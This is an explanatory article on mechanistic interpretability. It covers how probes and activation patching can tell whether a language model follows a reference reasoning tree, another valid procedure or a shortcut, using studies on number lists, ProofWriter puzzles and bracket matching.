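# Judging whether a model follows the correct reasoning tree when several procedures are valid

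## Reasoning trees, probes and three possible verdicts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using its internal values as well as its answers. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can answer many questions that take a person two or more steps. Some researchers in the field try to read those steps out of the network and compare them with a known correct solution. The comparison is hard to interpret because many of these questions have more than one correct solution. A model whose steps differ from the known solution may have solved the problem another way. Even if the steps match, they may match only on the examples tested.

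### A task and its tree

A reasoning tree is a diagram of a solution in which each node is a given statement or an intermediate result, and feeds the node above it. For example, the usual way to work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) is to add the numbers in each bracket, getting 5 both times, and then multiply the two sums to get 25. The tree for this solution has the four given numbers at the bottom, the two sums above them and the product at the top. In a logic puzzle, the bottom nodes are given facts and rules, and the nodes above them are conclusions.

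A reference tree is the one reasoning tree that a dataset or researcher has marked as correct for an example. A recovered tree is the reasoning tree that an interpretability method extracts from the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on logic puzzles, among other tasks, and removed puzzles for which the dataset listed several correct trees. This keeps a first experiment simple, but it excludes the examples where the choice between correct trees is clearest. The remaining puzzles may also have other correct trees that the dataset doesn't list.

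### Where the steps happen

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Part of what it adds comes from a small network that works on each position separately, and the rest comes from attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. A head gives each position it can read from an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1, and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

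A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields one token. A model that writes out its working can spread the steps over many passes and read back its own text. If a model must answer "25" at once, any computation of the two sums has to happen inside the layers. A step that needs another step's result must happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe this depth limit as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps.

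Still, models can do a fair amount of reasoning in one pass. Redwood Research tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written working, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that GPT-5.5, also without written working, has a 50% success rate on questions that take a person about three minutes.

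In one case, the values computed at each step appear in the order the reference tree requires. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a readout that ranks words by how strongly an internal vector disposes the model to produce them, now or later. The paper applies this readout to Claude Opus 4.5 on the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which the model correctly evaluates as 49. None of the values 21, 42 and 49 shows up in the first third of the layers. Then 21 reaches the top of the ranking, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 arrives only in the final layers.

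A step can vary in position as well as in layer. *All for One* (2025) reports that a stripped-down model still performs well on sums such as 42 + 20 - 15 when a few consecutive layers bring the numbers to the last position and only that position does any computing specific to the input. A researcher who looked for the first partial sum at the position of the second number could therefore miss it.

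### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from a model's internal values. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector *h* from one layer and position by a learned matrix *W*, adds a learned constant *b*, and converts the result into a prediction, *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*. To look for the first sum in the bracket task, a researcher would run the model on thousands of expressions (a + b) × (c + d), record the vector at the same layer and position each time, and train the probe to predict a + b. The expressions have to vary because both brackets in (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) equal 5, so a probe that returned 5 on that expression alone could be reading either sum.

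If the probe succeeds on fresh expressions, the vector contains enough information to work out a + b, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. If the probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

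Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network that computes values it doesn't use. The network takes three numbers x, y and z and outputs their sum. It computes three internal values: x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second and doesn't depend on the other two. For the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Probes can read x + y from the first value and z from the third without error, so anyone relying on probes would infer the tree (x + y) + z. But the network adds all three numbers at once, without using x + y as an intermediate step.

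### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

Activation patching takes three runs. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its internal values. Next, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

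A reasoning tree can give a much more precise prediction. Suppose we hypothesize that a network computing x + y + z stores x + y at a certain location. Geiger and colleagues run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the value at that location, and insert it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis holds, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Their tiny network fails this test. Replacing its first internal value with 9 leaves the output at 6, because the rest of the network doesn't use that value. Careless damage to a network can also change its output, but there is no reason to expect it to produce 12, so getting that specific answer is evidence for the hypothesis. Strictly, the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs, but researchers can test only a sample of pairs on a large model.

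The same logic works on large models, though less cleanly. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a Claude model answers 8, and the readout used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, a method similar to patching, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such exchanges produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have reached those answers without the intermediate concept, or the exchange may have replaced only part of that concept's representation.

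### The three verdicts

This kind of evidence can support three verdicts on a model. The model may follow the reference tree, meaning it computes the tree's intermediate results and uses them as the tree prescribes. It may follow another valid procedure, meaning another method that gives the right answer on every input the task covers, up to a stated size. Or it may use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the inputs seen or tested but fails on some others the task covers.

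Suppose three models compute (a + b) × (c + d) for all digits a, b, c and d from 0 to 9. The first adds the numbers in each bracket and multiplies the two sums. The second multiplies out the brackets and adds ac, ad, bc and bd. The third works like the first but keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 5 becomes 2.

| Procedure | Values on (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) | Values on (7 + 5) × (4 + 1) | Verdict |
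| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add brackets, multiply | 5, 5, then 25 | 12, 5, then 60 | Reference tree |
| Multiply out | 8, 2, 12, 3, then 25 | 28, 7, 20, 5, then 60 | Another valid procedure |
| Add without carrying, multiply | 5, 5, then 25 | 2, 5, then 10 | Shortcut |

If the test set uses only the digits 1 to 4, no bracket exceeds 8, so there is nothing to carry and all three models score 100%. Over the full range of digits, the third model is wrong on 6,885 of the 10,000 expressions, so a wider test would catch it. But no test of answers would separate the first two models, because the distributive law guarantees that they always give the same answer.

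Patching can separate them. We can take the value that supposedly holds the first sum from a run on (6 + 1) × (2 + 2) and insert it into a run on (2 + 3) × (4 + 1). The first model should answer 7 × 5 = 35. The second does not store a + b; if the patch replaced its first product, 8 would become 12 and the answer would be 29. But the third model also answers 35, since 6 + 1 needs no carrying. Its error shows up only when the patched sum needs a carry, as in (7 + 5) × (2 + 2), where it answers 10 and the reference tree predicts 60. A recovered tree can therefore have the right shape and pass a patching test even though one of its nodes computes the wrong function.

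Some mismatches are only differences in schedule, the order in which a model carries out the steps of one fixed tree. The reference tree for the bracket task leaves the schedule open, so the model may add the second bracket first, or both in the same layer. A different schedule changes when a value appears inside the model, but not which values appear. Equivalent trees are different trees that compute the same function because of a law such as commutativity or associativity, and moving from one to another does change which values appear. For x + y + z, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats each choice of the pair to add first as a rival hypothesis about the model. Neither a different schedule nor an equivalent tree changes any answer, but a shortcut changes the answer on some input.

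Regrouping can also save layers. Adding four numbers one after another takes three dependent steps, while (a + b) + (c + d) takes two, because the inner sums can be computed at the same time. A parallel procedure is a valid procedure that regroups steps this way. Some papers also call it a shortcut, which can be confusing because a parallel procedure gives no wrong answers within its stated size.

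Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) studied a task with more than one valid procedure in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on bracketed sums of whole numbers between -10 and 10. The recursive strategy finishes each bracket before using its result. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total from left to right and flips plus and minus where a bracket requires it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) works through the example (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)). The recursive strategy computes 2 - 3 = -1, then -1 + 7 = 6, then 5 - 6 = -1. The cumulative strategy computes 5 - 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 - 7 = -1. Just after reading the "3", a network using the recursive strategy should hold -1, and one using the cumulative strategy should hold 6.

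Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict the values that each strategy would produce at each word, and the cumulative values fitted better. Someone using the brackets as the reference tree would have recorded a mismatch and perhaps suspected a shortcut. The better interpretation is that the networks followed another valid procedure, though probes alone can't show whether they used the running total.

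Logic puzzles and graph searches can be worked in two directions. One of them, forward chaining, derives new facts from the given ones until it reaches the goal. From "Anna is a student", "students are members" and "members may borrow books", it first derives that Anna is a member and then that she may borrow books.

Backward chaining starts from the goal and looks for what would establish it, repeating this step until it reaches given facts. In the same puzzle, it goes from "Anna may borrow books" to "Anna is a member", then to the given fact that she is a student.

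Working in either direction produces the same reasoning tree here, but the order of the steps differs. In larger puzzles, the useless facts and rules considered along the way also differ.

### When the method misreads the model

A fourth possible outcome is that the method gives a wrong picture of what the model does. The tiny network above is one example, and probes can go wrong in other ways. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses the worry that a large probe may learn the task itself. In the bracket task, a probe with enough capacity could read a and b separately from the vector and add them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum. To guard against this, Hou and colleagues keep the probe simple and compare its score with the score on an untrained network.

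A probe can also learn a property that correlates with the intended label instead of the label itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a sentence was true but did badly on negated sentences, which suggests they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

The order in which values become readable can mislead too. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that chain several facts. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer did at the position of the question's subject. The model may have reached the final answer by another route, or it may have used the intermediate answer before the readout could detect it. The layer numbers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

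Patching is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of patching can lead to different interpretations, and suggests that some may push a model into states it never enters on ordinary text. A patch can also miss information that the model uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, exchanging one country for another inside a model changed the answer to match in 42 of 48 trials, but exchanging number words did so in none of 48. The paper suggests that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of its internal state that the method covers, or may store them in a form that does not line up with the method's vectors for number words. Under either explanation, the failed exchange does not show that the model works without the number.

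## Reading a reasoning tree from attention on ProofWriter and number lists

In December 2023, Hou and colleagues presented MechanisticProbe, a method for recovering a reasoning tree from a language model's attention weights. They wanted to find out whether models answer multi-step questions from memory or by working through the steps, and concluded that in many cases the models work through the steps and follow the reference tree. Their results support a weaker claim, that the attention weights contain information about which parts of the input matter and where each belongs in the tree. Other valid procedures could produce much the same attention pattern.

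The researchers used three tasks. In the first, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has to name the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. The reference tree has the k smallest numbers at the bottom and the k-th smallest at the top. The second task comes from ProofWriter, a dataset of puzzles in which the model has to decide whether a statement is true, given facts and rules in simple English. The third uses about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with annotated trees from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of middle-school science exam questions. For ProofWriter and ARC, the researchers used LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to reason in one forward pass.

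### From attention weights to a score

On a prompt of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights across its layers, heads and pairs of positions. Hou and colleagues keep only the weights from the last position to the others, because the model predicts the answer from the vector at that position. They then average these weights over the heads in each layer. For GPT-2, which has 12 layers, this leaves 192 weights for a list of 16 numbers.

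The researchers treat each multi-token statement in ProofWriter and ARC as a single node and ignore the attention within it. For each layer, they compute one attention weight from the question to each statement by averaging over the statement's tokens and taking the largest value over the question's tokens. Their formula instead takes the largest value in both steps, so it is unclear which version they ran. They leave out layers of LLaMA whose attention they could remove with little loss of accuracy. On ProofWriter, this leaves 19 of the 32 layers, or 14 in a version of the model they fine-tuned on the puzzles.

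Two nearest-neighbour classifiers then use these weights. The first predicts whether each statement belongs to the reference tree. The second receives only the statements that do belong to it and predicts the height of each, counting from 0 at the bottom. Each classifier finds the labelled examples with the most similar weights and assigns their majority label. The trees in the study have only one node at each height above 0, so the heights are enough to draw the tree.

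The researchers measure each classifier with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They calculate F1 separately for each class and take the average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Finally, they compare the result with the F1 of the same probe on an untrained model:

score = (F1 on the trained model − F1 on the untrained model) / (100 − F1 on the untrained model)

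For k = 2, the probe's F1 for picking out the two smallest numbers is 96.77 on the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 48.60 on an untrained one. The score is therefore (96.77 − 48.60) / (100 − 48.60), or about 93.7 on a scale of 100. A classifier can get an F1 of about 48 without identifying any relevant number. For k = 1, a classifier that called all 16 numbers irrelevant would have an F1 of 96.8 on the irrelevant numbers and 0 on the smallest one, for an average of 48.4, which is what the probe gets from an untrained GPT-2.

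The selection score is for finding the right statements or numbers, and the height score is for placing them in the tree.

### GPT-2 and the k-th smallest number

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8. Before fine-tuning, the model got no list right and neither score rose above 26. The fine-tuned models did much better on all three measures.

| k | Accuracy (%) | Selection score | Height score |
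| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.63 | 92.94 | (only one node) |
| 2 | 99.42 | 93.71 | 98.05 |
| 4 | 94.89 | 88.34 | 92.52 |
| 6 | 92.62 | 86.89 | 95.06 |
| 8 | 91.29 | 78.73 | 93.93 |

The researchers also ran the probe on the attention from the first layer alone, then from the first two layers, and so on. The selection score rises within a few layers, but the height score stays low until layer 10. Average attention over the test lists follows the same order. In the lower layers the last position attends to the k smallest numbers, and in the upper layers it concentrates on the k-th smallest.

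To check that the model uses this information, the researchers also removed attention heads and measured the effect on accuracy. For each head, they measured how much its attention concentrates on numbers of a particular rank and how much on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most concentrated on rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most concentrated on position had little effect. They take this as evidence of a causal relationship between the probing scores and accuracy, and conclude that GPT-2 follows the tree.

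### Other ways to find the same number

Suppose the list is 41, 7, 23, 68, 15 and k is 3. The reference tree selects the three smallest numbers, 7, 15 and 23, and takes the largest of them. A model could instead rank all five numbers from smallest to largest and output the third. It could also find the smallest number and then find the next larger number twice, going from 7 to 15 to 23. All three procedures are valid on any list without repeats.

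The two procedures can also look alike in the attention weights. The repeated search visits exactly the k smallest numbers and ends on the k-th. The ranking procedure may attend to the same numbers, because it can find that 23 is third by counting the numbers no larger than 23, which are 7, 15 and 23. The comparisons that place 41 and 68 could happen at other positions in the list, and the probe ignores attention from those positions.

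Removing attention heads doesn't distinguish between these procedures. They all depend on the size of the numbers, so each should fail without the heads that respond to rank. Because the lists are in random order, none of the procedures needs the heads that respond to position in the list. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the size information the probe detects, but any method that solves the task has to use that information.

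Activation patching could better distinguish these procedures. If the model searches from one number to the next, some location should hold 15 just before the last step, and replacing it with 23 should change the answer to 41. The reference tree predicts no such change because it has no node for the second smallest number alone. To test for ranking, we could change the stored rank of 23 from third to second. A model that selects the number ranked third would then no longer select 23. If the model stores only whether each number belongs to the group, the patch should have no effect, because 23 belongs to the group at either rank.

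Small transformers learn different mechanisms for closely related tasks. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a two-layer transformer to sort 16 numbers. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached perfect accuracy on random lists of that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some copies still sorted perfectly, while the others fell to nearly 0 accuracy. Removing the first attention layer made every copy fail, so that test alone would have missed the difference. Pruning GPT-2's rank-sensitive heads may have the same weakness, since it removes something that every procedure needs.

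The copies that didn't need the second layer spread noticeable attention over 3.6 candidates on average when finding the next number. They sometimes give the most attention to a wrong candidate and still output the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network after the attention layer select among the candidates.

These copies fail on lists of consecutive integers, which the two-layer solutions sort correctly. Such lists are very rare in random data, so both kinds score 100% on the usual test. If the task covers every list of distinct numbers, the copies that fail are using a shortcut. The same researchers also found two kinds of solution when they trained the network to find the minimum of 16 numbers, which is the k = 1 task with repeats allowed. This time the copies that used both layers did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum, and the others had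 more trouble with duplicates. We could also test the fine-tuned GPT-2 models on closely spaced numbers. The sorting and minimum-finding networks had one head per layer and no position information, so their results don't show which method GPT-2 learned.

There is also evidence that transformers can learn to search for the next larger number. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer model that sorts lists of ten numbers and attends to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. But it runs a new forward pass for each number it writes, while GPT-2 would have to fit up to seven such steps into 12 layers. The two phases in GPT-2's average attention are also some evidence against a search that moves up by one number per layer.

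In many of their models, the two heads split the number range between them. If GPT-2 does this, removing a head could stop the model from handling some range of values without removing a step of the procedure. Averaging over heads, as MechanisticProbe does, would hide this split.

On longer lists, some of GPT-2's correct answers may come from a shortcut. When Hou and colleagues used lists of 64 numbers, accuracy at finding the kth smallest fell to about 15% as k rose to 32. The selection score stayed above 30, but the height score reached 0 at around k = 20. They infer that the model carries out the two steps in sequence and that the second fails first. This doesn't explain the remaining correct answers. A model could get some of them by picking the number nearest the middle of the range, since the 32nd smallest of 64 random numbers is usually close to the middle. This rule would be right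 about one time in ten. For the 8th smallest of 16, it would be right about one time in five, so it can't explain the 91% accuracy on the shorter lists.

### LLaMA on ProofWriter and ARC

Hou and colleagues tested two versions of LLaMA on ProofWriter, one given four solved examples in its prompt and one whose attention parameters they fine-tuned on the puzzles. The table shows results for puzzles whose proof applies one rule, with different numbers of statements in the prompt. The fine-tuned model answers 100% of them correctly regardless of the number of statements.

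| Statements | Accuracy with four examples (%) | Selection score with four examples | Selection score, fine-tuned | Height score, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

Different layers again seem to handle different steps. In the version with four examples, the selection score stops rising at layer 2, while the height score keeps rising until the middle layers. The researchers interpret this as the model first finding the useful statements and then reasoning with them.

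I would be cautious about both halves of that interpretation.

Two statements can stand out by layer 2 because they share words with the question. If the question is whether Erin is rough, the fact "Erin is cold" shares a name and the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough" shares an adjective. Similarly, in a proof with one rule, the facts are at height 0 and the rule is at height 1, so a probe could get every height right by telling facts from rules. Comparing with an untrained model doesn't remove this problem, because a trained model may treat "if" sentences differently from facts even if it doesn't apply them. A useful control would be to run the same classifier on facts and rules that the proof doesn't use. If it separated those equally well, the height score would be weak evidence of reasoning.

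The height score correlates with accuracy. Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 puzzles and calculated LLaMA's accuracy and both probing scores on each, using the version with four examples. The correlation with accuracy was 0.71 for the height score and 0.27 for the selection score, and the two scores had almost no correlation with each other. They also negated one irrelevant statement in each puzzle, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 70 and rose by around 4% where it was high. So the height score measures something that matters for performance. That could be the reference procedure or how clearly the model separates facts from rules, which would help with several procedures.

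### Perfect answers with a low selection score

With 24 statements, the fine-tuned model answers every question correctly, but its selection score is only 17.33. This score is calculated from an F1 of 57.34, compared with 48.40 for an untrained model. If the probe's F1 on the irrelevant statements is about 95, its F1 on the relevant ones is about 20.

Part of the decline from 48.14 at 4 statements comes from how F1 is calculated. If a probe always found 80% of the relevant statements and wrongly picked 10% of the irrelevant ones, its score with one relevant fact and one relevant rule would fall from about 60 at 4 statements to about 51 at 24, because there would be more irrelevant statements to pick by mistake. The actual decline is much larger, so the relevant statements must also be harder to recognize from the pooled weights.

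The model may still follow the reference tree in a way that these weights don't show. For example, it could apply the rule at the rule's own position, where it can attend to any fact earlier in the prompt. The question's tokens would then need to attend only to the conclusion, and would give little attention to the fact itself. Averaging over heads could also hide the relevant attention. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads per layer, so a single head that gives all its weight to one token adds only about 0.03 to the average.

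The model might also use exhaustive forward chaining, deriving whatever it can from all 24 statements and then checking whether the statement in the question is among the results. This procedure is valid for puzzles small enough to fit in the available layers. It also uses irrelevant facts and rules, so we should expect a low selection score.

The model could also be using a shortcut, such as a statistical cue that predicts the answer throughout the dataset. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test puzzles come from the same source as the training puzzles.

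Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. If the model applies the rule at the rule's position, patching the conclusion there should change the answer. If it chains forward from everything, its vectors should contain conclusions irrelevant to the question, and a probe could look for them. To test for a shortcut, we would need puzzles in which the suspected cue and the proof give different answers. The height score of 94.42 can't distinguish the explanations, because the height classifier starts with the correct statements already picked out.

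On ARC questions with trees of depth 1, the selection score is 97.49, but LLaMA answers only 56.32% correctly. So a high selection score doesn't guarantee a right answer. On ProofWriter, the fine-tuned model gets every answer right without a high selection score.

### "Erin is white" and the excluded puzzles

Hou and colleagues give an example in which the order of reasoning is open. Among the 17 statements of one ProofWriter puzzle are these three:

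- Erin is cold.
- If someone is cold then they are rough.
- If someone is rough then they are white.

The question is whether Erin is white. The annotated tree goes from the fact "Erin is cold" to "Erin is rough" to "Erin is white". But a model could first combine the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and then apply this new rule to Erin. It would reach the same answer, with the new rule as its intermediate result instead of "Erin is rough".

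Both trees use the same three statements, so the selection score should be the same for both. In the annotated tree, the fact is at height 0 and the two rules are at heights 1 and 2. In the researchers' notation for the alternative, the rules are at heights 0 and 1 and the fact is at height 2. Because all three labels change, a model that combined the rules first could get a very low height score while reasoning correctly.

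Backward chaining produces the same annotated tree in a different order, with attention going to the last rule first. A researcher who identified the tree from the order in which attention reaches the statements could mistake it for a different tree.

A researcher could separate the two trees by replacing "Erin is cold" with a fact that doesn't make anyone cold. A model that starts from the fact could then no longer derive that Erin is rough, but one that combines the rules first could still form "If someone is cold then they are white", and the researcher could look for that link inside the model and patch it. Hou and colleagues write that they don't know which tree LLaMA uses. They don't try to find out, and they leave out ProofWriter puzzles with trees deeper than 1, about 30% of the data.

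The other reason for leaving a puzzle out is that it has several correct proofs, which is fairly common in puzzles of this kind. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) found in *multiPRover* that up to 13% of the rule puzzles that preceded ProofWriter had more than one correct proof, with a higher share among puzzles that need more steps. But removing these puzzles doesn't remove the ambiguity in the Erin example, where a single list of facts and rules can be combined in two orders, and longer chains allow more orders.

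The exclusions remove most of the multi-step reasoning from the ProofWriter experiment. In the cleaned test set, 24,270 puzzles need no rule, 12,044 have trees of depth 1, and the other 14,868 have deeper trees. The probing results on ProofWriter therefore cover at most one rule application and can't show how LLaMA handles a chain of rules.

The study does report results for ARC questions at depth 2, where the same ambiguity could arise. The selection score is 96.49. The height score is 53.40, compared with 61.73 at depth 1. The lower height score could mean that LLaMA reasons less reliably on the deeper questions, or that it more often combines the statements in another valid order. Its accuracy is only about 55%, so some mismatches probably come from failed reasoning.

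### Later attempts to recover the tree

Later researchers have moved from attention weights to the model's internal vectors, partly because attention patterns can be misleading even when a probe decodes them correctly. They have also added more causal tests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a small network that finds a path in a tree by climbing one level per layer.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, return to ProofWriter with much newer models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and with proofs up to depth 5. They represent each proof as a directed acyclic graph, which is like a tree except that one result can feed several later steps. For every statement in the reference proof, they give the model the puzzle followed by that statement and record the vectors over the statement's tokens. Linear probes then predict how deep the statement lies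 in the proof, how far it is from other statements, and which pairs of statements are directly linked. The predictions are best in the middle layers. They become much worse when the researchers give the model only the statement, so the statement's wording alone doesn't explain them.

They also tested whether this information affects the answers. While Qwen3-4B was writing its reasoning, they slightly changed its internal vectors so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the reference proof. They tried this on 121 puzzles the model had originally got wrong, with three runs each. Without the change, 47 of the 363 runs ended in a correct answer. One change raised this to 63, and further changes later in the text raised it to 73. On puzzles the model had originally got right, accuracy hardly changed.

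This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't settle which proof the model follows. The probe can only link statements that the researchers take from the reference proof. For the Erin puzzle, those would include "Erin is rough" but not "If someone is cold then they are white", so the probe could never recover the tree of a model that combined the rules first. In the steering test, moving the model towards one correct proof helped, but moving it towards another might have helped just as much.

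*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids rival routes by asking models for the shortest path between two nodes of a small binary tree, because a tree has only one such path. The researchers trained linear probes to find the directions in the model's vectors that encode depth and distance, then erased those directions. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, this lowered accuracy about as much as erasing an equal number of the directions along which its vectors vary most.

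The effect also appears on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though the evidence is weaker. Erasing the distance directions lowered the same reasoning model's score by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for random directions. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. These problems often allow several correct solutions, and Dawes and colleagues used a language model to derive the reference structure from the written steps. The test shows that the model needs the erased information, but a model that solved the problem another way might need it too.

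Training on answers alone may make a model less likely to learn the intended procedure. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports that small transformers had much more difficulty learning the intended deductive procedure from yes-or-no answers alone than from data that included written steps. The LLaMA model fine-tuned on ProofWriter also learned from true-or-false labels, so its perfect accuracy is weak evidence that it learned the annotated proof. The 2025 paper used chain-like problems and left puzzles with several proof paths for future work.

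## Bracket matching and what attention patterns fail to show

MechanisticProbe can recover a procedure only if attention weights reveal it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined this assumption on bracket matching, a task simple enough to allow proofs. They call methods "myopic" if they look at one part of a network at a time. They proved that a transformer can match brackets perfectly with attention weights that carry no information about which brackets match. The models they trained also usually lacked the expected attention pattern.

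### Two ways to match brackets

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which brackets of several types close in the right order. For example, "[()]" belongs to it but "([)]" doesn't. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and a bounded Dyck language limits this depth. The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. Several opening brackets may be possible, but the only closing bracket that can be correct is the one that matches the last bracket still open.

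The reference procedure uses a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes it when it is matched, so the next closing bracket must match the one on top. We might expect a transformer that follows this procedure to show stack-like attention, in which a head gives nearly all its weight to the most recent unclosed bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such patterns in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported them with a mathematical analysis in 2021.

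But a transformer can also find the open bracket with attention spread evenly over the whole string. Suppose the first layer works out the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, the head copies a vector *r* for a round bracket that opens at depth 1 and −*r* for the bracket that closes it. It does the same with *s* for square brackets and *u* for curly brackets at depth 2. On "( [ ] { }", the head adds up

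*r* + *s* − *s* + *u* − *u* = *r*

and divides by the number of positions. The matched pairs cancel, and the rest of the network can tell from *r* that a round bracket is open. If several brackets are open, each has its own vector for its depth, so the network can identify the deepest one. This is a valid procedure, but a picture of the attention weights would show the same shade everywhere.

### The balance condition

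The main theorem describes which attention patterns are compatible with perfect prediction. It covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, not its position. It also assumes that the normalization step after the second layer's attention keeps a vector's direction and discards its length.

Let *s(x, q)* be the score that sets how much attention a closing bracket *q* gives to an earlier bracket *x*, before the model turns scores into weights. Take an opening bracket *o* and the bracket *c* that closes it. The balance condition requires that

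*s(o, q) − s(c, q) = s(o, q′) − s(c, q′)*

for any two closing brackets *q* and *q′* that leave something open. In words, the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner has to be the same whichever closing bracket the attention comes from.

This follows because the contributions of a matched pair must cancel. A score *s* gives a weight proportional to *e^s*, so the pair adds a vector proportional to *e^s(o, q) v_o + e^s(c, q) v_c* to the total, where *v_o* and *v_c* are the vectors the head copies. For this sum to be zero, the two vectors must point in opposite directions, and *e^(s(o, q) − s(c, q))* must equal the length of *v_c* divided by the length of *v_o*. Those lengths don't depend on *q*, so the score gap *s(o, q) − s(c, q)* can't either.

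The contributions of a matched pair must cancel because residues can add up. If "[ ]" is inserted a thousand times after an open round bracket, the correct closing bracket is still round. But if each pair left a residue of 0.01 in the same direction, the thousand pairs would contribute 10, compared with 1 from the open bracket. After normalization, the vector would mostly reflect the inserted pairs, and with enough of them the model could no longer identify which bracket was open.

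The condition is necessary if the model minimizes its squared error at every length and every bracket contributes something that remains after normalization. It's also sufficient in the sense that Wen and colleagues can build a perfect model around any first layer and attention scores that satisfy it, provided the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the network after the attention step is large enough. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because every gap is zero, and the models Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

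A second theorem covers models that are nearly perfect on strings of length *N*. For these models, the residue from a matched pair must shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. But with two bracket types and equal chances of opening and closing, the theorem permits an error of at most (1/16)^*N* times a small constant, which is below 10^−39 by length 33. No ordinary training run gets close to that, so the theorem doesn't explain the attention patterns of a model with 97% accuracy.

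Wen and colleagues also proved a similar result for weights. Two transformers that compute different functions can share any given weight matrix, so you can't tell them apart by inspecting that matrix alone.

### What the trained models do

A proof that strange solutions exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. Every model correctly predicted at least 97% of closing brackets on strings of the same kind, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

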